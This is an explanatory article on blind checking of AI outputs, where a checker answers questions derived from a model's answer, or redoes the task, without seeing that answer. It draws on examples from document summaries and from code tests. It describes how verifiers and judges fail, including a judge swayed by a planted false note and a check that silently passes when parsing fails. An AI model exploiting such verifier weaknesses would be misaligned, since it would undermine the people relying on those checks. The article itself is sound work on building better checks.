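# Checking AI outputs with a verifier that does not see them

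## What does it mean to check an answer without seeing it?

In a blind check, a second model, a computer program or a person works out the same facts as an AI system without seeing its answer, and a comparison then shows whether the two results agree. Such checks are needed because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write fluently whether or not they have the facts right. They can misquote a document even when its text is part of their input. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models against this fault, describes wrong figures, muddled dates and faulty sums as particularly common in data-heavy work, even where the source text contains the right value.

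Suppose a model summarises a company's annual filing and writes that revenue was 48.3 million, when the filing gives 43.8 million. A second model receives the filing and the question "What was revenue?", without the summary, and answers 43.8 million. The mismatch flags the sentence for review. Somebody still has to check the filing to find out which model was wrong, since the second one could have read the previous year's figure.

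The process involves four roles. The *generator* is the AI system being tested, here the model that wrote the summary. The *question writer* reads the generator's output, picks out its claims (a claim is one statement that can be true or false independently of others) and turns them into questions that do not state the answers. The *checker* answers the questions from the evidence, meaning the documents, data or specification that the answer should follow from. The *comparer* sees both the generator's answer and the checker's, and decides whether they match.

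Li and colleagues divide the work in almost this way. Their Solver writes a response, their Proposer turns it into question-and-answer pairs without consulting the documents, and their Checker receives only the questions and the documents. A fixed rule then compares the numbers in the two sets of answers. The same model plays all three roles under different instructions, so the roles differ in what they receive and do but need not be separate models. The Checker is also instructed to reply "Cannot answer" when the documents lack the information. If the summary said the company had 1,200 employees and the filing contained no headcount, this reply would suggest that the number came from somewhere other than the filing.

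Some component has to see both answers to detect that 48.3 and 43.8 differ, so "blind" describes the checker, not the whole system. The checker must commit to an answer before the two results are compared. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into a check on models that answer questions about medical images. A model first records what it observes in the image without seeing the competing answers. The system freezes that record, and then a step called Bind compares it with the two answers, in random order, to decide which one the record supports.

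Comparing two numbers is trivial, but comparing two sentences takes more judgement. A summary might describe revenue as "slightly down" where the checker answers "fell by 2 per cent", and a comparer that is itself a language model can misjudge whether the two agree.

### Supported and true

Agreement between generator and checker is, at best, a sign that the evidence supports a claim. Evidence supports a claim if it states the claim or if the claim can be derived from it, but a supported claim can still be false. If the company had printed 43.8 million in its filing while its books showed 45.1 million, a careful generator and a careful checker would agree on 43.8 million, and both would be wrong about the company. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses this narrower standard of support. It gives human annotators a procedure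 for judging whether the statements in generated text are "supported by underlying sources".

Whether an answer is supported also depends on which evidence it is checked against. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) study AI agents that analyse tables through software tools. They alter what the tools return but not the tables themselves. In their running example, Store B has the highest revenue in the table, $450,000, but the tool returns that amount for Store A. An agent that answers Store A has reported the tool's output faithfully, but the table contradicts its answer. A checker that received only the tool's output would confirm Store A, even though opening the table would show the error.

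### How much the checker sees

Checking setups differ in how much of the generator's work the checker sees. The table lists them from most to least, and only the last two rows are blind checks.

| What the checker sees | In the filing example | Blind? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | The request, the filing, any drafts and the finished summary | No |
| The finished output | The filing and the summary, in a new session | No |
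| One claim | The filing and the sentence "Revenue was 48.3 million" | No |
| A question derived from a claim | The filing and "What was revenue?" | Yes |
| Only the original task | The filing and the instruction to summarise it | Yes |

Fresh-context review, in which a model checks an answer in a new session, is not a blind check because the model still sees the answer. The new session removes only the earlier conversation, including anything the model wrote there to justify its choices. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Some reviewers worked in the session that had produced the text, while others started in a new session with either the text alone or the text and the original request. Song found no significant advantage for fresh-context review over review in the original session.

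Designers can hide much more than the conversation from a verifier and still leave it access to the answer. *OpenSkill* (2026) describes a verifier that runs in a fresh session without the conversation, reasoning or code of the system under test. It is told to work out expected values itself, which makes it close to a blind check, but it shares a workspace with the finished output files and so could read the answer. In the protocol in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), the verifier keeps its own conversation history and never sees the other model's internal reasoning, but it does see the proposed answer, a sentence defending it, three to five supporting sub-claims and a paragraph of argument.

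A verifier that is shown only a single claim still sees the answer it is checking. The verifier in *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, receives only one entry from the record of a derivation and the full text of the entries on which it depends. It restates the claim in its own terms and, where it can, derives the result again by another route, but it knows from the start which result it is supposed to reach. In the filing example, changing "Revenue was 48.3 million" to "What was revenue?" removes the answer from what the verifier sees.

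### Answering questions or redoing the task

Blind checks come in two forms. In a question-based check, the checker answers questions that a question writer has drawn from the output. In a redo, which needs no question writer, the checker gets the original task and the evidence and does the work again.

Question-based checking grew out of research on automatic summaries. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, used one model to write questions about a summary and another to answer them twice, once from the source article and once from the summary. If X is the article, Y the summary and Q a question drawn from Y, the score is the average over many questions of

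D(answer to Q from X, answer to Q from Y),

where D measures how alike the two answers are. In practice they used around twenty questions for each summary and measured likeness by the words that the two answers had in common.

Their worked example is a summary of a rugby match report. The summary credited Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season, but the answer to "Who scored their first try of the season?" based on the article was Joel Moon. The summary also said Ryan Hall was sent to "Leeds Rhino" for the first time, when the article said he was sent to the sin-bin, and the question about that event was marked unanswerable. Another question asked how many matches the team had won. The answer from both texts was "six matches", which counted as agreement. But the article reports an unbeaten run of six matches, which could include draws, so a loosely worded question can let a doubtful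 claim through. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for judging factual consistency, describes the same procedure of asking, answering and comparing, with "no-answer" as a permitted reply.

Tao and Yin test a redo they call Double-pass. The agent answers the same query twice, without receiving its first answer on the second run, and the system keeps the second answer. With a comparer added, this would be a blind check. Tao and Yin compare it with Verification-only, in which the second run receives the first answer as an untrusted claim and must check it against the source data. Both procedures get two runs, with the same limits on steps and reply length. This matters for a fair test because a second attempt can succeed where the first failed for reasons unrelated to hiding the first answer.

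Which form suits a task depends largely on what has to be compared. Two runs that each end in one number are easy to compare, but two summaries of the same filing will include different facts and word them differently, and most of those differences are harmless. Questions avoid this problem by isolating one fact at a time, but they cover only what is in the generated text. If a summary leaves out a pending lawsuit, there will be no question about it. Some question-based methods, such as QuestEval, which *TRUE* covers, address this by also drawing questions from the source and answering them from the generated text.

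One system can use both forms. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, a model first answers the question about the medical image without seeing the candidate answer. The procedure then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about what is visible in the image, and a fresh session answers that question from the image alone.

### Rerunning a model to establish where a text came from

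Like a redo, the procedure in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) runs a model a second time, but its purpose is to detect a provider that promises the output of an expensive model and secretly substitutes a cheaper one, or that slips extra material into a genuine reply. A validator gives the original prompt and the first part of the reply to an identical copy of the promised model and checks whether the copy continues with exactly the same words. It should if the reply is genuine and the software, hardware and settings are the same. The test is quick because the validator can check just a short stretch of the reply. Regenerating the last 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 792-token reply took 2.59 seconds, against 32.13 seconds for the whole reply.

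This test checks whether the promised model wrote the text, and Chong and colleagues state that it does not reduce hallucination. If that model wrote that revenue was 48.3 million, an exact rerun will produce 48.3 million again and the text will pass, even if the figure is wrong. The validator is not blind either, because it has to see the output to continue it.

### Why a visible answer might distort the check

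One argument for hiding the answer from a verifier is that human proofreaders can miss errors when they already have the answer in mind. Someone who has just read "48.3 million" and looks for it in the filing may take 43.8 for a match, or find 48.3 on an unrelated line and stop there. Psychologists call the pull of a number already in mind "anchoring" and the habit of looking for support for what one already believes "confirmation bias". Li and colleagues hold that models behave similarly, and that a verifier given both the documents and the response tends to check whether the response is consistent with itself and neglects to check whether the documents support it. This is a hypothesis that needs testing.

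Seeing an answer could mislead a checker in more than one way. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, so a checker might accept a wrong answer because it would have produced a similar one. A checker might also defer to a verdict that seems authoritative. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model acting as judge inspected a database after a migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still marked the run as failed because a false note from a supposed expert had said to expect a failure. The note was a verdict on the work rather than the work itself, so the case is only indirect evidence about the effect of seeing an answer. It does show that a misleading hint can sway a checker even after it has looked at the evidence.

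Seeing the answer can also help a checker by showing it where to look. Tao and Yin remark that a prior answer "can focus a check but can also anchor it". *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured both effects in a simulated supply chain. Six AI agents each handled one step and filed a report, and an auditor model had to name the step where a fault had entered. Arslan then deleted only the clause in which an agent named the step it suspected. With one set of agents, this raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2% in cases where no agent had suspected the right step, but lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7% in cases where an agent had. In a second simulation, of a software delivery chain, the gain was larger and the loss was not statistically detectable.

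Whether hiding a conclusion helps therefore depends partly on how often the conclusion is right. A blind check somewhat limits the harm of hiding a correct answer, because the comparer still receives it. If the generator was right and the checker makes a mistake without that guidance, the result is a false alarm that someone can investigate. Hiding the answer would not prevent every failure, even if the hypothesis is correct. When Jin and colleagues had models answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the new answer matched or was compatible with the old error in 79.0% of cases.

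## How is an answer drawn from documents checked blind?

A written answer combines many facts, so a blind check must first separate them. Li and colleagues designed MARCH for training models, but its steps can also check a single finished answer. They publish the instructions for every role, which show how much the result depends on the wording of a question and on the rule for comparing two numbers.

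### What each role receives

The generator takes a user's query x and documents D and produces an answer y. The question writer extracts n claims from y and turns each into a pair (qᵢ, aᵢ), where qᵢ is a question and aᵢ is its answer according to y. The checker's answer to qᵢ is âᵢ.

| Role | Name in MARCH | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Solver | x and D | y |
| Question writer | Proposer | y | (q₁, a₁), …, (qₙ, aₙ) |
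| Checker | Checker | q₁, …, qₙ and D | â₁, …, âₙ |
| Comparer | A fixed rule | a₁, …, aₙ and â₁, …, âₙ | Whether every pair is equal |

The Solver is instructed to rely only on the documents. Without that restriction the check would be unfair, because the Solver could state something true that it learned in training but that the documents do not contain.

The question writer works without D, so it cannot correct a wrong figure while copying it. It also works without x, even though its instructions mention a user query. This can cause problems when y is short. If a user asks for a company's revenue in 2025 and the generator replies "It rose to 43.8 million", the question writer's input contains neither the company nor the year. Including the query would solve this with little risk of revealing the answer, because the user wrote the query before the answer existed.

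The comparer reads aᵢ, the question writer's copy of a figure in y, and never reads y itself. If y contains 43.8 and the question writer copies 48.3, the comparison will show an error that the generator did not make.

### Writing a question with only one answer

Under its instructions, the Proposer writes a question about every "critical" number in the text and decides for itself which numbers are critical. Each answer has to be a single number written in digits, not a range, and without a percentage sign or a "k" for thousands. Each question has to contain enough detail from the text that only one number can answer it.

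Li and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "In 2025, 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing." Their good question is "How many people will take the bar exam in the Beijing area in 2025?" Their bad one leaves out Beijing, so it could refer to the whole country or any city in it. If the checker found a national figure in the documents, it would answer with that, and the comparer would report a mismatch even though the generator was right.

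A question that leaves out a detail can also hide an error. Suppose the documents give 50 as the number for Beijing in 2024, but the generator attached it to 2025. If the question names no year, the checker will answer 50 too, and the wrong year will go unnoticed. If the question names 2025, the checker should reply that the documents contain no figure for that year.

A question of this kind tests only the number. The place and the year are given in the question, so the checker can challenge them only by declining to answer. A question writer could also ask where 50 people will take the exam, but this adds questions, and each one reveals the number 50 to the checker. MARCH would not use such a question anyway, because the answer is a place.

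Since the answers have no units, the question has to include them. A checker asked "What was revenue?" could answer 43.8, 43,800 or 43,800,000, depending on whether it counts in millions, thousands or single dollars. If the question is "What was revenue in 2025, in millions of dollars?", only 43.8 fits.

Some designs give the checker statements instead of questions. *MARCH Quality Self-Check*, the documentation for a software feature of the same name, describes a Proposer that passes on plain statements, for example that the Paris office opened in 2019. The Checker decides whether the retrieved context confirms each one, answering "Yes", "No" or "Unclear". This check is not blind, because the Checker sees each claim, though not the full response.

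### Answering from the documents

For every question, MARCH's Checker must first state its evidence and then give a bare number or "Cannot answer". The evidence line names the document the number came from, so a person settling a disagreement can go straight to the passage. Writing this line may also keep the model closer to the text, though the experiments do not isolate that effect.

Finding the right passage can be hard. In MuSiQue, one of the datasets Li and colleagues use for training, each query comes with about 20 documents, totaling about 11,200 words on average, and 88% of the documents are irrelevant. A checker can easily pick up a figure for the wrong year or the wrong group of people.

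To reduce such slips, MARCH runs the Checker several times on the same questions and takes the most common answer to each. A simple calculation shows the benefit. If each reply to a question has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three replies are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. But repeated runs of one model are rarely independent. If a table has a confusing layout and the model reads the wrong column every time, three runs will give the same wrong number and the vote will confirm it. Three runs can also give three different numbers, in which case there is no majority and the safest course is to treat the question as unanswered.

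The procedure also relies on the checker to abstain when it should. If a question contains the wrong year or place, the generator's error is exposed only if the checker declines to answer, and models are often poor at that. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) tested 25 models on questions that required gathering facts from several Wikipedia pages, and found that they almost never declined appropriately when they lacked the evidence. Those models had to search for their own evidence, whereas the checker here is given the documents and an explicit option to abstain. The result is still a reason to test a checker's abstentions before relying on them, for example by including questions that the documents cannot answer.

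A checker can also abstain too readily. The Checker's instructions forbid it to infer anything that the documents do not explicitly mention, which, read strictly, rules out arithmetic. Suppose a filing lists revenue for four quarters and the generator adds them up. A correct total follows from the evidence, but a strict checker will return "Cannot answer" whether the total is right or wrong. This is an odd gap, since Li and colleagues designed the system partly to catch faulty sums. Allowing calculation, and requiring the checker to show it in the evidence line, would close the gap.

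### Comparing the two answers

MARCH's comparer counts two answers as a match only if their numbers are identical, and it passes the whole response only if every pair matches. A few lines of ordinary code can do this without a model, so the same answers get the same result on every run.

Requiring an exact match means rejecting answers over differences that do not matter. If the filing gives research spending as 6.14 million and the summary rounds it to 6.1 million, most readers would accept the summary, but an exact comparison would reject it. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an automated research system with a verifier that checks the figures in the papers the system writes. The verifier converts between percentages and fractions and between milliseconds and seconds, then accepts a number within a tolerance of the cited evidence. This verifier is not blind, because it starts from the claim,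 but a comparer in a blind check can use the same rule.

The tolerance has to suit the kind of number. Allowing a difference of 1% works for revenue, but it would treat the years 2024 and 2025 as equal. A better rule for rounded figures is to round the checker's answer to the precision the generator used. Then 6.14 from the checker matches 6.1 from the generator, while 43.8 and 48.3 still differ. Years, dates and small counts should match exactly.

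Free-text answers are harder to compare. The early question-based methods for summaries counted shared words, which can give badly wrong results, since "the board approved the merger" and "the board rejected the merger" have four of their five words in common. A language model can judge meaning better, but it needs a clear instruction to test whether the checker's answer implies the generator's, which is a stricter standard than similarity. If the generator wrote "March" and the checker answers "12 March", the evidence supports the claim. If the answers are swapped, the day has no support yet, although the two do not conflict.

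ScientistOne's verifier uses a different method for each type of claim. It compares numbers within a tolerance, uses a model to judge whether a cited work's abstract supports the statement attached to it, and checks method descriptions by their overlap with the experimental log. A comparer could be split the same way, with code for numbers and dates and a model only for the rest.

A mismatch may come from a misreading by the checker, an ambiguous question, or a figure that the question writer copied incorrectly. The documents may also contradict each other, for instance when a filing corrects a figure from the previous year, so that both answers have a source. Or the comparer may have judged two equivalent answers to be different. In several of these cases, replacing the generator's answer with the checker's would make a correct text wrong.

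A match can also be misleading. Li and colleagues give a full example in which the Solver describes a form of parkinsonism found on the island of Guadeloupe. The response gives the share of patients with hallucinations as 52–59%, and the Proposer writes one question for each end of the range. The Checker returns 52 and 59, so both match. But its evidence lines, drawn from two separate documents, show that 52% applies to patients with one form of the disease and 59% to patients with another, while the response presents them as a range for the whole syndrome. The comparer checks only the numbers, so it cannot detect this discrepancy.

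Errors of this kind stay hidden if people review only the mismatches. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) addresses this problem in a system that checks medical claims against retrieved passages. An audit of rejected claims could not show how many wrong claims the system had accepted, so a clinical expert also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. These were all 11 claims on which a second model disagreed with the acceptance and a random sample of 89 on which it agreed. Anyone who regularly runs a blind check could estimate its misses the same way, by having a person review some of the matches.

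### Match, mismatch and unresolved

Since a checker may abstain, a comparison has three possible outcomes. A match means the two answers agree under the chosen rule. A mismatch means the checker found a different answer in the evidence. The claim is unresolved if the checker abstained or its replies produced no majority.

MARCH treats "Cannot answer" like any other mismatch with the generator's number, so the whole response fails. The cardiology system's verifier labels claims as supported, refuted or unverifiable, but the system rejects only the refuted ones, so unverifiable claims pass. If a generator made up a headcount and both checkers correctly reported that the documents did not mention it, MARCH would reject the response, while the cardiology system would let the claim through.

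Treating abstentions as failures penalizes correct calculations and outside knowledge, and it rewards a generator for leaving them out. Treating abstentions as passes lets through invented details, because the documents usually don't mention them. If a person will read the answer, it is better to list unresolved claims separately from mismatches, since the reader needs to find a source for an unresolved claim but can check a mismatch by comparing two figures.

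It also helps to record why a claim is unresolved, so that a broken link is not mistaken for an invented fact. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for reports written by AI research agents, labels a claim "Error" when the check could not run, for example because the cited page was behind a paywall or did not load, and "Not Supported" when the source is irrelevant or contains no basis for the claim.

A technical failure can also make an unchecked response look as if it passed. In *MARCH Quality Self-Check*, if the software cannot read the Proposer's output, it may fall back to an empty list of claims. An empty list produces no flags, so the response appears to have passed unless the software reports the failure.

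Reporting a result for each claim, rather than a single pass or fail, also prevents one checker error from causing a whole response to be rejected. Suppose the checker's majority answer is wrong 2.8% of the time, as in the calculation above, and each error causes a mismatch. If a response contains 20 claims, all correct, and errors on different questions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.972²⁰, or about 43%. With one false alarm, an all-or-nothing rule would reject the response, while a list of results would show 19 matches and one mismatch to look up.

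### One paragraph from start to finish

Consider again the annual filing from the earlier example. This time the generator writes a longer summary:

> The company had revenue of 48.3 million dollars in 2025 and spent 6.1 million on research, or 14 per cent of revenue. It had 27 shops at the end of the year and 1,200 employees. The board approved a merger with a competitor, and the company is well placed for the years ahead.

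The filing gives revenue of 43.8 million and research spending of 6.14 million, without a percentage. It lists 31 shops at the start of the year and 27 at the end, but gives no headcount. It also reports that the board rejected the merger.

Following the Proposer's rules, the question writer produces five questions. The checker answers each of them three times.

| Question | Generator | Checker's three replies | Verdict |
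|---|---|---|---|
| What was the company's revenue in 2025, in millions of dollars? | 48.3 | 43.8, 43.8, 43.8 | Mismatch |
| How much did the company spend on research in 2025, in millions of dollars? | 6.1 | 6.14, 6.14, 6.14 | Match after rounding |
| What percentage of its revenue did the company spend on research in 2025? | 14 | Cannot answer, 14, Cannot answer | Unresolved |
| How many shops did the company have at the end of 2025? | 27 | 27, 31, 27 | Match |
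| How many employees did the company have in 2025? | 1,200 | Cannot answer, three times | Unresolved |

Under MARCH's rule, only the number of shops would match, and the whole summary would fail. With rounding and a third verdict allowed, two claims match, one does not, and two are unresolved.

The reviewer opens the filing at the passage named in the checker's evidence line and sees that revenue was 43.8 million. Dividing 6.14 by 43.8 gives 14%, so the percentage is right. Revenue of 48.3 million would have given about 13%, which suggests that the generator had the correct figure and swapped two digits when writing it down. The headcount has no source in the filing, so the reviewer either finds a source elsewhere or deletes the headcount.

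The vote also helped on the fourth question, where one reply used the figure from the start of the year and was outvoted. With a single run, the check might have flagged a correct number as wrong. But no question covered the claim about the merger, which is the most serious error in the summary.

### The cost in model calls

MARCH puts all the questions into one prompt, and the Checker answers them in one reply. Writing the answer takes one model call, writing the questions takes another, and sampling the Checker's reply m times takes m more, so the total is 2 + m calls regardless of the number of claims. If the system sends each question separately, each of the n claims needs m calls, and the total rises to 2 + nm.

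In the filing example, n = 5 and m = 3, so the check takes 5 calls with the questions asked together and 17 with them asked separately. Comparing the numbers in code adds no calls. Using a model to compare the answers adds one call if it compares the whole list at once, or n calls if it compares one pair at a time, so the check takes at most 22 calls.

The checker needs the documents on every call, so the amount of reading matters as much as the number of calls. The average MuSiQue collection has about 11,200 words, so three samples mean reading about 34,000 words, while fifteen separate calls mean reading 168,000. The separate calls can run at the same time, so the user need not wait much longer, but each one still costs money. Retrieving only the passages relevant to each question reduces the reading, but it can miss a passage the checker needs.

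Asking each question in a separate call prevents a mistake in one answer from carrying over to the next. It also prevents one question from revealing the answer to another, as a question about how many of the 27 shops made a profit would reveal the number of shops. Chain-of-Verification, an earlier method in which a model answers questions about its own draft, has a version that keeps the questions apart for a similar reason. A compromise is to send all the questions together first, then repeat separately those that led to a mismatch or an abstention.

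Products tend to limit how much they check and for how long. *MARCH Quality Self-Check* runs one Proposer call and one Checker call for each response. Its documentation describes this as doubling the number of calls, but the total is three, including the original call. By default, it checks at most ten claims and allows five seconds for the whole check. If a call times out twice, the software skips the check, logs a warning and delivers the response.

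### Claims that get no question

MARCH checks only numbers, which leaves much of an answer unchecked. The response about parkinsonism on Guadeloupe lists seven features of the disease, but the Proposer's five questions cover only three. No question tested whether patients respond to levodopa, the standard drug for Parkinson's disease, or whether eating soursop, a tropical fruit, is associated with the illness. A doctor or patient might well care more about those two statements than about any of the percentages.

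The Proposer wrote no question for even some of the numbers. The response also put the share of patients with tremor at ">50%", which is not a bare number, and the Proposer left it out, although it had split the range for hallucinations into two questions. The format of the answers therefore influences which claims the system checks.

Allowing answers in words would cover most of the missing facts. "What did the board decide about the merger?" has a short answer that a checker can find in the filing, and a model can easily tell "approved" from "rejected". But no passage settles a judgement, such as whether the company is "well placed for the years ahead". A question writer could ask about the facts behind the judgement, such as debt or orders, but only if the summary mentions them. Otherwise, a reader has to decide whether they agree with the judgement.

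The question writer may also miss some of the claims that could be checked. *FactReview* (2026) presents a system for checking the claims in research papers and compares the claims it finds with those that people find. Three people read each paper and listed its verifiable claims before seeing the system's list. The researchers then merged the lists and removed duplicates and invalid claims. On average, a participant had found 68.3% of the claims on the merged list, and the system had found 88.1%. Both figures probably overstate completeness, since the merged list omits any claim that neither the people nor the system noticed.

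A blind check should therefore report how much of the answer it covered. For the filing summary, it would mark each of the five figures with its verdict and label the last sentence as unchecked, so that nobody assumes the merger was confirmed because it wasn't flagged.

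## How are code and specifications checked blind?

For code, the evidence is the specification, which describes what the program should do, and the generator's answer is the program. A model that has not seen the program can help check it blind in two main ways. It can write tests from the specification, or it can write a second program whose results a comparer checks against the first program's.

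A short function illustrates both. `can_arrange` takes a list of numbers and returns the largest position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Positions count from 0, so the right answer for [1, 2, 4, 3, 5] is 3. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, discuss a faulty version that works like this:

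```
def can_arrange(arr):
    for i in range(len(arr) - 1, 1, -1):
        if arr[i] < arr[i - 1]:
            return i
    return -1
```

The loop works backwards from the end of the list, which is a sensible way to find the largest position. But it stops at position 2, so it never compares the first two numbers.

### Tests written from the specification

A test consists of an input and an expected result, which software engineers call an oracle. The blind test writer receives the specification and the function's name and parameters, which it needs to call the function, but not the function's code. It works out the expected results itself. Ordinary software then runs the program and compares its outputs with those results.

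| Input | Expected result | Faulty program's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4, 3, 5] | 3 | 3 | Match |
| [1, 2, 3] | −1 | −1 | Match |
| [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] | 1 | −1 | Mismatch |

The third test exposes the bug because the only drop in that list is between the first two numbers.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) makes blind checking the first phase of a framework for checking software written by AI agents. The verifier writes tests from the specification and the program's public interface, and must finalize them before reading any code. For software that keeps records between calls, such as a payment service, the tests cover sequences of operations, including forbidden sequences such as paying twice.

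A blind test writer can also get the expected result wrong, so a failed test may come from a mistake in the test, just as a mismatch over a document may come from a mistake by the checker. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) took ten past bugs from a Java library and described in everyday language what each function should do. Five models then wrote code to compute the expected results from those descriptions alone. Code from the weakest model, Mistral-7B, agreed with a hand-written reference in 66% of test cases on average, compared with 89% for the strongest, DeepSeek-V3. All five models handled a time-zone lookup correctly, but none handled a rule that depended on counting digits. Ten bugs from one library is a small sample, and stronger models now exist.

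### A second implementation

For the other method, a second model receives the specification of `can_arrange` and writes its own version. It might search from the front and remember the last drop it finds:

```
def can_arrange_2(arr):
    result = -1
    for i in range(1, len(arr)):
        if arr[i] < arr[i - 1]:
            result = i
    return result
```

On [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the first program returns −1 and the second returns 1. A computer can compare the programs this way on thousands of inputs, because the comparison doesn't require knowing the right answers. This is called differential testing. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that if the results differ, at least one program has a bug, while agreement only makes it more likely that both are right.

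The choice of inputs matters more than their number. The two versions of `can_arrange` differ only when the list's single drop is from its first number to its second. For n different numbers in random order, the chance of that is (n − 1)/n!. This is one in 30 for five numbers but one in 403,200 for ten, so testing 10,000 random lists of ten numbers would probably miss the bug. Testing random lists of two or three numbers would reveal it almost immediately.

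A difference proves a bug only if the specification allows a single right answer. If the task were to return any position with a drop, two correct programs could return different positions. The specification must also cover the inputs. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) warns that expected results obtained by running programs can agree with each other and still be meaningless if the input falls outside the written requirement. For instance, the specification of `can_arrange` doesn't cover a list with a missing value, so it would not matter whether two programs agreed on such a list.

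Some systems generate several programs and choose the expected output by vote. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes TrickCatcher, which runs the program under test and a set of generated variants on the same inputs. Where variants disagree with the program, TrickCatcher takes the variants' most common result as the expected one. This fails if most of the variants contain the same mistake. Effort is another limit, since a second version of a five-line function takes little work, but a second version of a payment service means building the service twice.

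### What happens when the test writer sees the code

Many test generators start from the code instead. Older tools such as EvoSuite and Randoop record what a program currently returns and treat that as correct, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains. The resulting tests can detect later changes in the program's behaviour, but not bugs that are already there. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies and found that 17 took the expected results from the code. None of those 17 checked the results against an outside specification.

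A language model could in principle do better, because it can often guess what a function should do from its name and surroundings. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how much faulty code misleads models when they write tests. The study used 318 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) with 233 known bugs from Defects4J. This is a collection of real bugs in open-source projects, and it includes a repaired version of each program. Eleven models from six developers wrote the tests. Two were run both with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 settings.

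One of the methods, `StringUtils.equals`, should check whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if Java stores them in different types of object, such as `String` and `StringBuilder`. The buggy version uses `String`'s own `equals` method, which returns true only if the other object is also a `String`, so it treats "abc" in a `String` as different from "abc" in a `StringBuilder`. A model that saw this code wrote a test asserting that the two are not equal. The test passes on the buggy version and would fail on a repaired one. Given the repaired code, the same model wrote a test asserting that the two are equal.

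Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the repaired one, and effective if it does the reverse. When models saw the buggy code, they averaged 138 misguided tests (3.8% of their tests) and 104 effective ones (3.0%). When they saw the repaired code, they averaged 16 misguided tests and 304 effective ones. The settings that produced the most effective tests from repaired code also tended to produce the most misguided tests from buggy code. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so figures for current ones may differ, but this correlation is no reason to expect more capable models to be harder to mislead.

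In the study's remedy, a model first reads the code and describes what the method is meant to do, without quoting the code. The test writer then receives this description in place of the method's code, along with the method's signature and some of the surrounding class. In the `equals` example, this produced a test with the correct assertion. In a more elaborate version, the model looks for logical mistakes and missing safeguards before it writes the description. The table gives averages over the 13 settings.

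| What the test writer receives | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Buggy methods caught (of 318) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| Buggy code and a description | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 174 | 138 | 54 |
| Neither code nor description | 64 | 95 | 55 |
| Description only | 113 | 187 | 73 |
| Description only, written after a search for bugs | 87 | 230 | 87 |

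Neither adding a description while leaving the code in view nor adding an instruction to look for bugs helped much. Models given neither the code nor a description caught bugs in more methods than models given the code, even though they had to guess the required behaviour. Even the best procedure caught bugs in 87 of 318 buggy methods, or 27%. About 18% of its tests were false alarms that failed on both the buggy and the repaired version, while 5% found the bug.

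This remedy is only partly blind, because whoever writes the description sees the buggy code and can copy the bug into the description. Zhao and colleagues inspected all 318 descriptions from each of two models and found that 15% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% of those by Qwen3-Coder-Plus preserved the bug. A specification written before the code would avoid this problem, but the procedure is meant for the common case in which nobody wrote one.

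### Tests that are too weak

A blind test writer with the right specification can still miss a bug. In the same inspection, 198 of Gemini's descriptions contained the correct behaviour, but the tests written from them exposed the bug in only 80 methods. For example, the first two tests of `can_arrange` have correct expected results and together run every line of the faulty program, but the program passes both.

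Developers often judge tests by coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. The two weak tests have full coverage. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared tests written by developers with tests written by a model on 52 Python tasks. The developers' tests ran 85% of lines on average and the model's ran 88%. On the 29 tasks that involved real bugs, the developers' tests caught 17% of the bugs and the model's caught 69%. The model had received the patch that fixed each bug, so the comparison was neither blind nor fair, but it does show that coverage is a poor guide to what tests will catch.

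Mutation testing measures the strength of tests more directly. It starts with a program that passes its tests, makes copies that each contain one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on each copy, called a mutant. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the tests would also miss a real bug of that kind. Suppose the generator had written `can_arrange` correctly, and the checker had only the first two tests from the earlier table.

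| Change to the correct program | Killed by the first two tests? | A test that kills it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop stops at position 2 | No | [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] should give 1 |
| Equal neighbours count as a drop | No | [2, 2] should give −1 |
| The program returns the first drop, not the last | No | [5, 4, 6, 2] should give 3 |

The two tests kill none of the three mutants, and adding the tests in the last column kills them all.

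Creating mutants and writing tests that kill them requires reading the code, which a blind test writer is not allowed to do. *Themis*, a tool by the developer dscherm, has blind agents write tests for AI-written code, then uses a separate agent that can read the code to look for surviving mutants and report them as warnings. In Sion and April's framework, the verifier reads the code in a second phase and can add tests but not change the blind ones.

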